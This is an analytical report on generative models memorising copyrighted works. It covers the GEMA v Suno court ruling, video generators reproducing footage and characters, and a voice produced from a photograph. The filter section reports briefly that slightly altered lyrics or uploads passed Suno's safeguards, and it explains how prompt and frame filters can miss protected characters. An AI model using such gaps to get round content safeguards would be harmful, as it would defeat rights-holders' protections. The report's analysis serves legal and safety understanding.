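| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | Almost the whole chorus melody; the same key, tempo and sequence of sections | Some notes in the verse; no intro or outro |
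| "Big in Japan" | 124 | A counterpart for every note of the verse melody; the build-up to the chorus | Some chords; simpler synthesiser riffs |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | The exchange between verse and chorus; the bass riff | Notes in the sung replies; simpler bass; different string parts |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | The verse melody, with one small change | A doubled beat; no closing trumpet solo |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | The rhythm of the verse and chorus; the contrast between them | A partly different chorus melody; little of the accompaniment |
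| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain only) | 4 | The repeated melody; a bass that alternates between two notes | Some notes a semitone lower; details of the bass |

The judges listened to the originals and the six recordings at a hearing in March 2026 and compared transcriptions from the parties' experts. They had to decide whether an average listener would recognise creative elements of the original. They counted themselves as average listeners and declined to appoint an expert on this point. Their bar-by-bar explanations are more informative than a similarity score from a language model. However, the judges knew which original to expect in each recording, and the judgment describes no blind comparison.

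The court described several of Suno's recordings as simplified versions of the originals, and the chorus of "Rasputin" as something like a second, lower voice to the original tune. That was enough, because copyright in a composition also covers altered versions in which its creative elements remain recognisable. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* goes further than these findings and calls the recordings indistinguishable from the originals.

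GEMA relied only on rights in the compositions, not on rights in the lyrics or the original sound recordings. This choice suits the experiment because the user supplied the words in each recording. Only the music, which the user did not supply, is evidence of what the model had stored.

### From the recording back to the model

The court reasoned that the music could have come from the prompt, from chance or from the model. The prompts contained no music, and in the judges' view lyrics and a genre do not determine a tune. The judges ruled out chance because the songs are complex and the matches extensive. They concluded that the music came from the model, which had processed the originals during training.

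According to the judges, this inference works only if the tester knows that the song was in the training data, the prompt leaves the musical result open, and the output is complex enough to make a coincidence implausible. GEMA could meet the first condition because Suno did not deny using the songs, an advantage most outsiders lack. The court noted that researchers can otherwise measure the probabilities a model assigns to its output, which tend to be unusually high for memorised material. This usually requires access to those probabilities, which Suno's users did not have.

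A rough calculation shows that chance is a poor explanation for the resemblance, even with 176 attempts. If someone who knows the genre could guess each note of a 20-note phrase correctly one time in three, the probability of guessing all 20 would be one in 3²⁰, or about one in 3.5 billion. Across the 352 recordings that 176 prompts produce, the probability of at least one complete match would be about one in ten million. The one-in-three figure is invented, and the court accepted looser matches than this, which makes coincidence more likely. But each song has several phrases, and the recordings followed the originals through whole sections, which makes it less likely. Suno did not argue that the resemblance was accidental.

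The judges then had to decide whether a memorised song counts as a copy. German law treats any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if people can perceive the work through it, directly or with a device. Suno argued that its parameters contain only statistical relationships and that no "parameter player" exists to make them audible. The court answered that the song generator makes the music audible on an ordinary computer. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound, and to a type of JPEG file whose information is scattered throughout the file. On this view, nobody has to identify which parameters hold "Forever Young".

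Suno also relied on the German and European exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them automatically. The court accepted that the exception can cover preparing training data, but held that it does not cover songs that remain in the finished model, because storing a work goes beyond extracting patterns from it. It added that Suno could not use the exception anyway, since it had obtained the recordings by circumventing YouTube's download protection.

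The finding is technically weak because no independent expert examined the model's parameters. Suno asked the court to appoint one to determine whether the songs were stored. The judges refused, partly because they considered what counts as a reproduction to be a legal question, and partly because Suno had offered no plausible alternative account of how the recordings came about. Their inference is convincing for the music they recognised, but it cannot show how much else of each song the model holds, or how many other songs. Six recordings chosen by one party do not establish the claim GEMA's general counsel made after the ruling, that AI systems store significant quantities of almost complete works.

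The judges cited Roh and colleagues' study as evidence that music models can memorise songs and that Suno is particularly vulnerable. Because GEMA's prompts used exact lyrics, the ruling does not depend on the study's less certain claims about phonetic prompts.

### Suno's objections

#### Do the lyrics determine the music?

Suno argued that complete lyrics are a more detailed instruction than GEMA admitted. The number of syllables, their stresses and the cadence of the lines restrict the rhythm and, according to Suno, the contour of the melody. A model that has learned how songs usually work might therefore produce something similar to the original without having stored it.

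The court agreed that words have some influence on the music. A stressed syllable usually falls on a strong beat, for instance. But the same words fit many melodies, and a composer can turn them into a slow ballad or a fast dance song. The words do not determine the key, the chords, the tempo or the intervals between notes.

This answer is stronger for some songs than for others. Syllables could hardly explain why a verse of "Forever Young" matches the original melody except for one small note. In "Rasputin" the match depends more on rhythm, and the judges said the identical rhythm helps listeners recognise the chorus even though its melody is different. Lyrics constrain rhythm, so part of that match could have come from the prompt. The same applies to the sung replies in "Daddy Cool", which have the original rhythm but not all the original notes. Both recordings share other features with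 the originals, so the objection weakens the evidence for these songs but doesn't remove it.

A control could have settled whether the lyrics largely determined the melody. Suno collected the recordings of the six songs between early 2023 and mid-2024. A tester could enter the lyrics, title and genre of songs written later and compare the results with the real tunes. If lyrics largely determined the melody, Suno should come close to these tunes as well. The judgment mentions no such test by either side, although Suno could easily have run one.

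Suno also helped GEMA's case by conceding to the court that training data can contain several versions of a work, which strengthens the statistical link between the work's title, genre or lyrics and its musical properties. Suno said that if a user enters such details, especially ones that are rare in the training data, the output will tend to have similar properties. It called these learned probabilities and denied that they amount to a stored song. But this account comes close to describing how lyrics could retrieve a song, and much of the remaining dispute is about whether to call the result memorisation.

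#### Did GEMA provoke the result?

Suno said that GEMA had deliberately extracted the songs through thousands of complex prompts over several months. GEMA had sent 3,779 prompts, but only 338 concerned the six songs, and the court disregarded the rest.

The court also rejected the idea that repetition had steered the model. Each attempt was independent and used the same words and parameters, so the probabilities stayed the same. The situation would have been different if GEMA had revised each request based on the previous result to bring the output closer to the original.

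This is correct for any single recording. Repetition still affects which recording the court hears, because someone who generates hundreds can submit the closest match. This selection makes a model look more prone to copying than it is, but it cannot add a melody the model would never produce. It matters a great deal for estimating how often the model copies, but much less for deciding whether it can.

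Suno's terms of use prohibited entering copyrighted lyrics without permission, and the company said people did not normally use the product this way. The court found the terms irrelevant to whether the model had memorised anything. It also pointed to YouTube tutorials on making covers of famous songs with Suno, so GEMA's prompts resembled something ordinary users were trying to do.

#### Is there enough room in the model?

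According to Suno, its parameters are mathematically too small to hold even 1% of the training data. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA claimed only that six songs were in the model. The arithmetic supports the court. Suno trained on millions of recordings, and 1% of a million is 10,000. Even a limit of 0.01% would leave room for 100 songs per million.

A composition also needs far less space than a recording. A melody of 300 notes, with one byte for each note's pitch and one for its length, takes 600 bytes. A three-minute MP3 at a common quality of 128 kilobits per second takes about 2.9 million bytes. The model's parameters don't store melodies as lists of notes, but a calculation based on complete audio files is weak evidence about whether a model can retain tunes.

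Suno also asked why its model would have stored these six songs in particular. The court held that GEMA did not have to explain this. The likely reason is repetition in the training data, as the court noted in its review of the research. GEMA may also have chosen these songs because they gave clear results.

### Who is responsible for the recordings

Suno argued that the person who writes the prompt is responsible for the output. In its view, GEMA had made the recordings itself with a tool Suno merely provided, much as someone might copy a broadcast with a recorder. If this were right, a provider could train on any song and leave the legal risk to whoever typed the lyrics.

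The court held Suno responsible for the recordings because Suno had selected the training data and designed and trained the model, and the prompts had not specified the music. The user had only started the process. Unlike a recorder, which copies whatever its owner feeds into it, Suno's model supplied the composition. For the same reason, the recordings were Suno's own content, so Suno could not use the European rule that protects hosting services from liability for material their users upload.

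This reasoning depends on the prompts. The judges suggested that responsibility might shift to a user who provokes a particular output, for example by repeatedly adjusting a request, but they did not say when that would happen. A user who uploads a recording supplies the melody. A user who rewrites lyrics to get past a filter is plainly aiming at a particular song but still relies on the model for the tune. The judgment does not settle either case. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) summarises the result as liability for the provider and not the user, which is accurate for GEMA's prompts but too broad as a general rule.

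The court also found that Suno had been at least negligent. Researchers had shown in 2021 that people could extract training data from language models, so a company that builds generative models had reason to expect the problem.

### Why 176 attempts defeated one claim

GEMA lost on one point, its argument that Suno makes the songs available to the public. In German law, this means that people can access a work from places and at times of their choosing, as they can with streaming services and download sites. The judges decided that GEMA had not proved this, because a user who may need up to 176 identical prompts to obtain a song cannot get it whenever they like.

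GEMA said that many of its other recordings also infringed copyright and that it had submitted only the clearest. Suno disputed this, and GEMA did not produce the others, although it did submit recordings of songs that were not part of the case. Since GEMA had to prove its claim, the judges relied on the one recording per song that it had submitted. GEMA may have lost this part of the lawsuit because it showed only its best examples.

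The other claims survived because they do not require reliable access. One clear reproduction is enough to show that the model contains a song. Each infringing recording is also itself a copy, however many failed attempts came before it. The claim about copying for training did not depend on the number of prompts, because Suno had copied the songs before anyone entered one.

The court also found that Suno communicates the songs to the public, which is covered by a wider right that applies even if people cannot choose when to access them. It was enough that anyone could register and could then obtain the music. Suno had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024, and the judges considered the public large enough even if only one in four or one in 176 prompts produced a recognisable song. They had no figures for how many visitors entered the lyrics of these songs, but did not need them because the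 legal test concerns how many people could have access.

These two findings are in some tension, because the court held that Suno keeps the songs ready for users to retrieve, but also that users cannot retrieve them when they choose. The difference between the songs adds to the tension. A user might have obtained "Mambo No. 5" in one sitting, since four prompts produce eight recordings and a free account allowed ten a day. For "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 176 prompts would have produced 352 recordings, which would have taken 36 days on a free account or cost about $7 at the subscription price of two cents per recording. The court did not distinguish between the songs on this point.

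The law firm CMS reported in its summary that Suno's outputs infringed the right of making available, but the court dismissed that claim.

### Why the counts are not a failure rate

GEMA entered four prompts for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". These counts don't measure how easily Suno reproduces each song, because they don't show how many of the prompts succeeded.

GEMA may have continued with "Atemlos durch die Nacht" because the first recordings failed or, just as possibly, because it had a good match after five attempts and wanted a better one. The judgment does not explain why the testers stopped when they did. If the submitted recording was the only infringing one, the rate for this song was one in 352 recordings. If GEMA was right that other recordings also infringed, the rate was higher, but the judgment does not show by how much. For all six songs together, the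 evidence shows only that at least six of about 676 recordings, or 0.9%, were recognisable copies.

The six songs may also be unrepresentative. GEMA sent more than ten times as many prompts about other music as about these songs. If it tried many songs and sued over those with the clearest results, the six would overstate the risk for a typical song. It may instead have chosen them because they were famous or because their authors were willing to take part. The court did not need to find out which, because it was ruling on particular works.

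GEMA told the court that Suno reliably produces infringing music, while Suno maintained that infringement was extremely rare if it happened at all. The 676 recordings that GEMA kept could help resolve this disagreement if listeners who did not know which song to expect judged them all against a standard fixed in advance. A developer would also have to choose the songs before seeing any results and decide how many trials to run.

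### What Suno's filters change

Suno told the court that its lyric filters reliably prevent users from entering copyrighted lyrics word for word. GEMA replied that Suno had no such safeguards when the lawsuit began on 21 January 2025. In February 2025, a Reddit user expressed surprise that Suno had returned an error message for original lyrics. This suggests a recent change, which would fit GEMA's account, but one user's surprise is weak evidence of when the filter began.

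Suno's filters could not defeat the claim about the model, because blocking a prompt does not remove a song from the parameters. Suno also cited the filters to defend its training under American law. It pointed out that Meta had won a similar case even though an expert could make Meta's language model reproduce small excerpts from books in 60% of attempts. The Munich judges found the difference in quantity decisive, because those excerpts were no longer than 50 words and punctuation marks, whereas Suno had produced recognisable versions of whole songs.

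Suno's claim was also narrow, since it concerned only verbatim lyrics. In April 2026 The Verge, an American technology news site, tested the safeguards and found that slightly altered lyrics and recordings could pass. Both accounts can be true, because a filter for exact lyrics would prevent anyone from repeating GEMA's test exactly, but users could still get the songs by making small edits.

The finding about recordings matters because an altered upload gives the system the melody directly. A lyric filter does not protect against such uploads, and a resemblance obtained this way would not support the Munich court's inference.

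### Other courts and the appeal

The same chamber had already ruled in GEMA's favour against OpenAI in November 2025 (case 42 O 14139/24). It found that OpenAI had stored and reproduced protected song lyrics in the models behind ChatGPT. The comparison there was simpler, because the works and the outputs were both text. OpenAI's appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

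The English High Court reached a different conclusion about an image generator, also in November 2025. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The court held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because its parameters did not store or reproduce them. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a journalists' union newsletter article, says that the Munich ruling directly contradicts the English one.

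The conflict may be narrower than that. Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs before the English judgment, so the remaining claims did not depend on whether generated images reproduced particular photographs. The Munich court had recordings in which it could recognise particular songs, and it acknowledged that not all models memorise their training data. Both courts could therefore be right about the systems before them. An English case with evidence like GEMA's would test the legal disagreement more clearly.

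The Munich judges also applied American law, because Suno had trained its model in the United States. American copyright law permits some unlicensed copying as fair use, and in 2025 two judges in California ruled that training language models on books could qualify. The Munich court distinguished both decisions because neither involved outputs that reproduced substantial parts of the books. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes a conditional ruling, under which unlicensed training infringes copyright if the model then reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts.

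A German court's reading of American law does not bind American courts, where Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and its competitor Udio in June 2024. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025 and agreed on a licensing partnership. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno on the day of the Munich judgment, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*, while Udio had settled with Universal and Warner. Koda, the Danish collecting society, had also brought a claim against Suno.

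Suno rejected the Munich ruling and said on the same day that it was considering an appeal. The judgment was not final when Reed Smith summarised it. The court nevertheless allowed GEMA to enforce the bans on copying and communicating the six songs before any appeal ends, if it puts up security of €150,000 for each ban. Suno must also disclose its related revenue and pay damages for four of the songs, in an amount not yet set. Only the bans cover "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", because one of their three authors had not signed an agreement with GEMA for the lawsuit.

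## Text prompts that bring back known footage and characters

Lyrics can steer a video generator as well as a song generator. Roh and colleagues tested this on Google's Veo 3, which produces video with sound. They entered either lyrics from Eminem's "Lose Yourself" or sound-alike versions of them, without describing the visuals. Veo 3 generated scenes resembling the song's official video from the sound-alike lyrics, and the exact lyrics produced a closer match, with a male rapper in a hoodie in dimly lit urban settings.

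The researchers also describe the voice and rhythm of the clip made from the exact lyrics as strikingly close to the original recording. When they entered "Jingle Bells", Veo consistently produced music that followed the song's tune. Veo did not block the exact words of "Lose Yourself", which Suno would have rejected.

Roh and colleagues conclude that the sound of words can retrieve memorised pictures. Their evidence is a set of example clips, and they do not report how many videos they generated or how many resembled the originals. They ran the controls from the song experiment (random lyrics and paraphrases) only on Suno. The clips show what Veo can produce from lyrics, but not how often or why it produces those scenes.

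### A remembered video or a stereotype of rap

Rap is easy to recognise from its dense rhymes and phrasing, even when the words make little sense. The altered lyrics keep the rhymes and even a "yo". A model trained on many rap videos might respond with a man in a hoodie on a dark street without having stored any one video. Roh and colleagues say that Veo also reproduced performers' identities, but their description of a hooded male rapper fits many performers. To show that Veo reproduced Eminem's identity, viewers or face-recognition software would have to pick him out from other rappers.

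A language model may also have supplied the scene. Veo's prompt rewriter could have recognised the song and added a description of the official video, which Veo then followed like any other visual instructions. The scene would then come from training on text about the song rather than on its footage. Testers could check this by switching the rewriter off or by reading the rewritten prompt.

The music is better evidence of memorisation than the pictures, because a general idea of a Christmas song would not include the exact melody of "Jingle Bells". But the song dates from the nineteenth century and has been recorded many times, so the result does not show that Veo memorised a particular recording. For "Lose Yourself", the researchers reported only their own impression of the similarity and published no scores for Veo's audio.

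A controlled comparison could test whether Veo reproduces footage it has memorized or only draws a typical rap scene. Testers would choose ten rap songs whose official videos look very different, including some set in daylight or indoors, and generate three clips from altered versions of each song's lyrics. Viewers who did not know which song a clip came from would watch it without sound and choose the official video it most resembled. If Veo only drew a typical rap scene, they would be right about one time in ten, and the chance of seven or more correct answers out of 30 would be less than 3%.

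Two more sets of clips would help explain a positive result. Clips generated from paraphrased lyrics would test whether a song's subject is enough to suggest its setting. Clips generated from new raps with the same rhyme patterns would measure how often Veo produces a hooded man on a dark street for a song that has no video. If it does so most of the time, the published example is weak evidence that the lyrics of "Lose Yourself" brought back its video.

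### What video models retain

Partial memorisation can look much like a stereotype. In *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026), researchers made CogVideoX-2b, an open text-to-video model, memorise single clips and saved its state at several points during training. At first, its outputs were unrelated to the clip. Later, they all showed the right scene and its characteristic motion, such as a breaking wave or a spinning top, but details of appearance still varied with the random noise each video started from. By the end, the model reproduced the training clip whatever noise it started from.

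The rapper in Veo's clip would fit the middle stage, in which a model has the setting and the action but not the individual. He would fit a model with no memory of the video equally well, so the comparison above needs several songs, not just a closer look at one clip. The CogVideoX experiment also deliberately stored one clip at a time in the model. It shows the order in which details become fixed, but not how often a commercial model trained on a huge collection reaches the last stage.

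*VidLeaks* (2026) addresses a related question, whether an outsider can tell that a particular video was in the training data. The method relies on memorised scenes developing in much the same way each time. A tester enters the same description repeatedly and uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text as lists of numbers, to summarise every frame. Each frame after the first then receives a consistency score:

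C_i = ½ × [cos(f_i, f_{i−1}) + cos(f_i, f_0)]

Here f_i is the list of numbers for frame i, f_0 is the list for the opening frame, and cos measures how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. A frame's score is the average of its similarity to the previous frame and to the opening frame, so similarities of 0.98 and 0.90 give a score of 0.94. The tester calculates how much the score at each position varies across the repeated videos. In the experiments, the scores varied less for descriptions of training videos than for descriptions of other videos.

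The researchers chose this measure because comparing exact movements proved unreliable. Video models learn the kind of motion that belongs in a scene, such as the general look of moving water, more than the path of each object. A film studio could therefore find that a model has learned from its footage even if no generated shot follows the original exactly. Stable output alone does not show copying, because a description of an empty room may produce stable videos whether or not the model trained on that room. A tester therefore needs similar videos from outside the training set for comparison.

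These experiments show more about how video models memorise than about how often commercial ones return training footage. No developer appears to have published this rate for a video generator, and there seems to be no video equivalent of the ACE-Step finding, in which researchers could match 2.2% of songs to the right original.

### Seedance 2.0 and the studios

A text-to-video model can reproduce a famous character without memorising any particular shot. Spider-Man, for example, appears in films, trailers, comics, toys and fan art, so a model can learn his costume from many different images. ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026, and within days users' clips included recognisable characters and actors.

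The best-known clip showed Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop. Irish director Ruairí Robinson, who posted it, said it came from a two-line prompt, according to Thubron's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 AI video generator sparks Hollywood outcry after viral clip*. Another filmmaker said a single line had produced a sketch with the comedian Larry David, according to Asia Financial's *ByteDance Vows Changes Amid Hollywood Anger Over AI Video Model*. Other users posted a lightsaber duel between Darth Vader and Deadpool and a 15-second version of "The Lord of the Rings".

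The clips show that Seedance could produce these figures, but they are poor evidence of how reliably it did so, because people post their most striking results and rarely mention failed attempts. The accounts of the prompts also come from the users themselves. If a user uploaded a photograph of Cruise as a reference, that photograph, rather than the model's training data, would have supplied his face.

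Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter on 13 February, accusing it of supplying Seedance with a pirated library of characters from Star Wars, Marvel and other franchises. Paramount sent its own letter a day later, and Netflix, Warner Bros. and Sony soon followed. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major American studios, wrote on 20 February. It said that social media was full of infringing videos "publicly attributed to Seedance" after one week, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

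The MPA's examples included SpongeBob SquarePants and visuals that replicated a scene from the series "Stranger Things", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood strikes first AI copyright truce with ByteDance* (2026). The scene is more informative about memorisation because a close match would point to footage or stills from that episode, while SpongeBob could come from many different pictures. ByteDance has not disclosed its training data, so outsiders cannot check either explanation.

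Information Age's *China's Seedance AI video model freaks out Hollywood* quotes an expert, Weatherall, who thought the model's clips were perhaps too short to infringe the copyright in a story. But characters such as Spider-Man and Mario derive from drawings and other artistic works, which have their own protection, so a clip can infringe even if it has a new plot and new camera angles and copies no particular footage. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA made a different complaint, about the unauthorised use of its members' faces and voices.

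#### A paused launch

ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards. It had planned to release Seedance 2.0 worldwide in mid-March, through its cloud service and a separate app, but postponed the launch while engineers worked on new filters and lawyers dealt with the complaints. The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*, which relies on reporting by The Information, says that paying users in China found that Seedance rejected harmless prompts much more often than before. Business customers reportedly had to keep their videos within China and commit to spend at least 10 million yuan, about $1.45 million.

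By 26 March, after a short pause, ByteDance had begun an international release through CapCut, according to OECD's *ByteDance Deploys AI Video Generator Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Concerns* (2026). CapCut marked the videos with an invisible watermark. Its block on uploaded faces and characters keeps users from supplying a character's appearance directly, but it does not affect what the model can reproduce from its training data when given only a text prompt.

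On 17 August the MPA announced an agreement with ByteDance, its first with an AI company. It is a memorandum of understanding that covers Seedance and the image generator Seedream on TikTok, CapCut, Dreamina and other services, according to TV Technology's *MPA, ByteDance Reach AI Copyright Protection Deal*. The MPA would not tell the Los Angeles Times what the safeguards were, so outsiders cannot tell whether ByteDance now checks prompts, frames or both, or how many characters it protects. The public statements focus on what the products generate and do not commit ByteDance to retraining its models without the studios' films.

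#### MiniMax and the limits of a lawsuit

In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo, in the United States. They accused it of letting users generate the studios' characters. When Disney wrote to ByteDance five months later, The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 is so good at copying Disney characters* described this suit and one against the image generator Midjourney as parts of the same campaign.

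A lawsuit could reveal more than letters and user posts, because a court can order a company to disclose its training data and tests. But Andres Guadamuz, a copyright lawyer quoted in the same article, pointed out that ByteDance could ignore an American suit, since it no longer had a known presence in the country. A default judgment is worth little unless the winner can enforce it where the company has assets, and Chinese courts have been unwilling to enforce American copyright claims. A judgment against MiniMax could be hard to enforce for the same reason. The agreement with ByteDance offers the studios changes to the product without the need to enforce a judgment, but it gives outsiders no evidence about the model.

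### Whether Seedance 2.5 blocks the same requests

ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, and both ByteDance and the MPA said it better protected intellectual property. The trade publication Deadline then reported research in which the new model blocked attempts to generate Hollywood material. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, a brief summary of that report, does not name the researchers or give the number of prompts.

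Those details determine how much the result means. If testers tried 20 prompts and Seedance blocked them all, the true success rate of such prompts could still be almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 blocked prompts, the upper limit would fall to 1%. The kind of prompt matters as much as the number, since a simple list of banned words could block every prompt in a test that uses only the names of famous characters. A test of text prompts would also not cover the 50 reference files that Seedance 2.5 accepts. A good result means less if the filter also refuses many harmless requests, which was a complaint users in China had made about the previous version.

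A laboratory at the University of Hong Kong's business school tested more than ten video generators, according to a summary by Inc. Russia. The earlier model, Seedance 2.0 Pro, came first for video quality with 3.84 points out of 5, ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 (3.47) and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro (3.27), but only sixth for safety. Hailuo-2.3, from the company the studios had sued, came first for safety and ninth for quality.

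Hailuo may still have been generating film characters despite this ranking. The safety test combined copyright with misinformation, violence, discrimination and illegal activity, so a model could lead overall and still do badly on copyright. The ranking does show that a generator's quality and the strength of its filters can differ widely. A more capable model is likely to draw a more recognisable Spider-Man when a prompt gets through, which makes a gap in its filter more serious.

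### Why blocking a name is not enough

Video models learn from captions that describe clothing, colours, objects and actions, so they link those words to pictures just as they do names. A user who describes a character's costume without giving the name may get that character, and no single word in the description looks suspicious.

Famous characters are especially easy to describe because their designers made them distinctive. Suppose a character has five visible features, each shared by one character in ten. If the features are independent, only one character in 100,000 has all five. An operator cannot ban the words for these features, since each appears in many harmless requests. It could use a language model to check whether a whole description points to a protected character, but this requires a threshold for how closely a description can match the character before the model refuses.

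A prompt may bring back known characters without naming or describing them. Asia Financial reproduces a post by Charles Curran with a clip in which Hayden Christensen and Natalie Portman appear as their Star Wars characters in a sketch about data centres. The prompt in the post was for a meme about the debate over AI and included no film, character or actor names. If this was the whole prompt, the system supplied the characters, perhaps because they appear in a popular meme, and a filter on the user's words would have found nothing to block. If a prompt rewriter added the names, a second check on the rewritten prompt could have caught them.

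#### What checking frames adds

Checking a video's frames can detect a protected character however the user requested it, because Darth Vader looks much the same whether the user typed his name, described his costume or uploaded a drawing. An operator can convert frames from the finished video into numerical summaries and compare these with a library of protected characters. The library has to include every character the operator wants to block, seen from enough angles and in enough styles for a match.

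A filter that compares whole frames can miss copied characters. *TACO* (2026), a study of image generators, distinguishes global memorisation, which reproduces an entire training picture, from local memorisation, which reproduces only part of one. With local memorisation, a known character could appear in a new street, taking up a small part of the frame and having little effect on its overall summary. The filter would have to find each figure and compare it separately.

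*TACO* also describes a signal of memorisation that does not require a library. When an image generator reproduces a memorised picture, the results it calculates with and without the prompt tend to differ by an unusually large amount. An operator could watch for this difference during generation, before any frames exist to check. The signal may not work for a character in a new pose, because the model is then combining things it has learned rather than reproducing one picture.

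Longer videos make frame checks harder. A filter that examines one frame per second has a 50% chance of missing a character who is visible for half a second. Examining more frames reduces such misses but creates more chances for false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags one frame in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent, then at one frame per second it would wrongly block 1.5% of harmless 15-second clips but 16% of harmless three-minute videos. Three minutes is the longest video that Seedance 2.5 can make on Dreamina (Dreamina, 2026). The real increase would be smaller because neighbouring frames look alike, so the filter's errors tend to occur together.

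Even when a filter correctly identifies a character, the video may or may not be allowed. Disney agreed in December 2025 to let OpenAI's Sora use characters including Mickey Mouse, so the same video could be licensed on one service and infringing on another. A filter needs a record of such licences, and someone has to decide how it should treat parody or a child in a Spider-Man costume.

A character library would also miss the hooded rapper, who matches no protected character. Roh and colleagues suggest comparing the video with the prompt in such cases. If the prompt mentions confetti and the video shows a rapper on a dark street, the mismatch may indicate memorised material. This check would not flag a Spider-Man video made from a description of Spider-Man, since the video matches the request. It would also struggle with lyrics, because they rarely describe a scene, so almost any video would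 have to add one.

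## Seedance 2.0 and the voice produced from a photograph

Video generators can also fill in missing details about real people. In February 2026 Pan Tianhong, the founder of the Chinese media outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a photograph of his face to Seedance 2.0 and received a video with a voice that TechNode described as nearly identical to his. He said he had supplied no text or voice recording, according to the Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026). The tool also recreated his office and showed him from behind, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*.

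One person ran this demonstration and judged the result himself. The three reports don't say how many clips he generated, how much of the office was visible in the photograph, or whether anyone compared the voices blind.

### What ByteDance restricted

Seedance 2.0 entered open testing on Jimeng, ByteDance's AI video platform in China, on Saturday 7 February. Pan posted his video on Monday, and the same day Jimeng stopped accepting realistic photos or videos of people as references. The Jimeng app and Doubao, another ByteDance AI app, also added a live check that requires users to record their own face and voice before creating a digital double of themselves. When the model officially launched on Thursday, the web versions of both products and Doubao's desktop program refused all real faces, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2026). Sixth Tone describes a narrower block on celebrity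 faces, but Jimeng's statement covered realistic photos and videos of anyone.

ByteDance restricted the uploads that had revealed Seedance 2.0's ability to generate a voice from a face, though TechNode reported that the company had suspended the ability itself. The model generates picture and sound together, so it has to produce a voice for every speaking person it shows, and none of the announced changes affected how it determines that voice. Seedance 2.5 uses the same joint design, so it may have the same ability.

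ByteDance's published quality tests would not have caught the problem. The technical report *Seedance 2.0* rates videos made from images on six qualities, including how well they preserve the image and how closely the sound follows the prompt. None of the six measures whether a voice the user didn't request sounds like the person in the picture.

### Memory, inference or a generous ear

Seedance may have memorised Pan's face and voice together. He is a popular online presenter, so the training data may include many clips of him speaking on camera. His photograph would then have led the model to reproduce his voice, much as the lyrics in the Munich case led a model to reproduce the music that went with them. Outsiders cannot check whether ByteDance trained the model on his videos.

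The office could be the best evidence of memorisation, because a person's face doesn't show what their workplace looks like. If Pan's photograph had a blank background and the video showed his actual office, the model must have learned about the room from other images. If the photograph showed part of the office, the model could have filled in the rest plausibly. The view of Pan from behind is weaker evidence, because a model can largely infer how someone looks from the back by seeing their hair, build and clothes from the front.

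Alternatively, the model may have inferred a voice from Pan's appearance. Age, sex and build are visible in a photograph and related to how people sound. A model trained on recordings of many people talking could learn these relationships and give Pan a voice typical of men like him, even if its training data did not include him.

It is also possible that the voice was only roughly similar and that listeners overrated the match. Seeing Pan's face while they listened may have led them to expect his voice. But *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) points out that people who know a speaker well may notice differences that strangers miss. Pan and his regular viewers know his voice, so a merely similar one should have been less likely to fool them.

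Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, asked listeners who didn't know the speakers to judge whether two recordings with different words came from the same person. The listeners said yes about 80% of the time when one recording was real and the other was a commercial clone of the same speaker, but only about 11% of the time when the recordings came from two real people with similar voices.

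A voice of the right general type would therefore rarely pass for Pan's in a single blind comparison, but repeated attempts make a pass more likely. If he generated six clips and each had an independent 11% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%.

### How much of a voice a face reveals

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *On Learning Associations of Faces and Voices*, played participants a ten-second recording of a stranger and asked them to choose the speaker from two photographs. Participants were right 71.4% of the time when the two people pictured were the same sex, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 65.0% when the two also had the same ethnicity, and to 58.4% when they also shared an age group and first language. Most of the participants' advantage over guessing therefore came from demographic cues.

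The reverse task is closer to what Seedance did. Participants saw one face and chose between two voices, again from people of the same sex, ethnicity, age group and first language. They were right 55.2% of the time.

Even this small advantage may not be real. *Matching novel face and voice identity using static and dynamic facial images* (Smith, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) found that people could match voices to moving, speaking faces but not to still photographs. In *Explaining face-voice matching decisions* (2021), participants' matching was above chance according to a simple statistical test, but not reliably so once the analysis allowed for differences between participants, speakers and recordings.

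Software may pick up cues that people miss. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can I Hear Your Face?*, built a system that generates voices from a single photograph and tested whether voice-login services would accept them. The researchers distinguish vocal traits related to the face, such as pitch, from those that depend on the throat and nasal cavity. Because a photograph does not show the throat or nasal cavity, they generated 100 candidate voices for each face.

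WeChat's voice login accepted an average of 29.7% of these voices across ten volunteers, compared with 9.7% of voices chosen only by age and sex. The face therefore gave the system useful information beyond those two traits. The rate ranged from 2% to 65% across volunteers, so a close match for one person is weak evidence of how well the method works for others.

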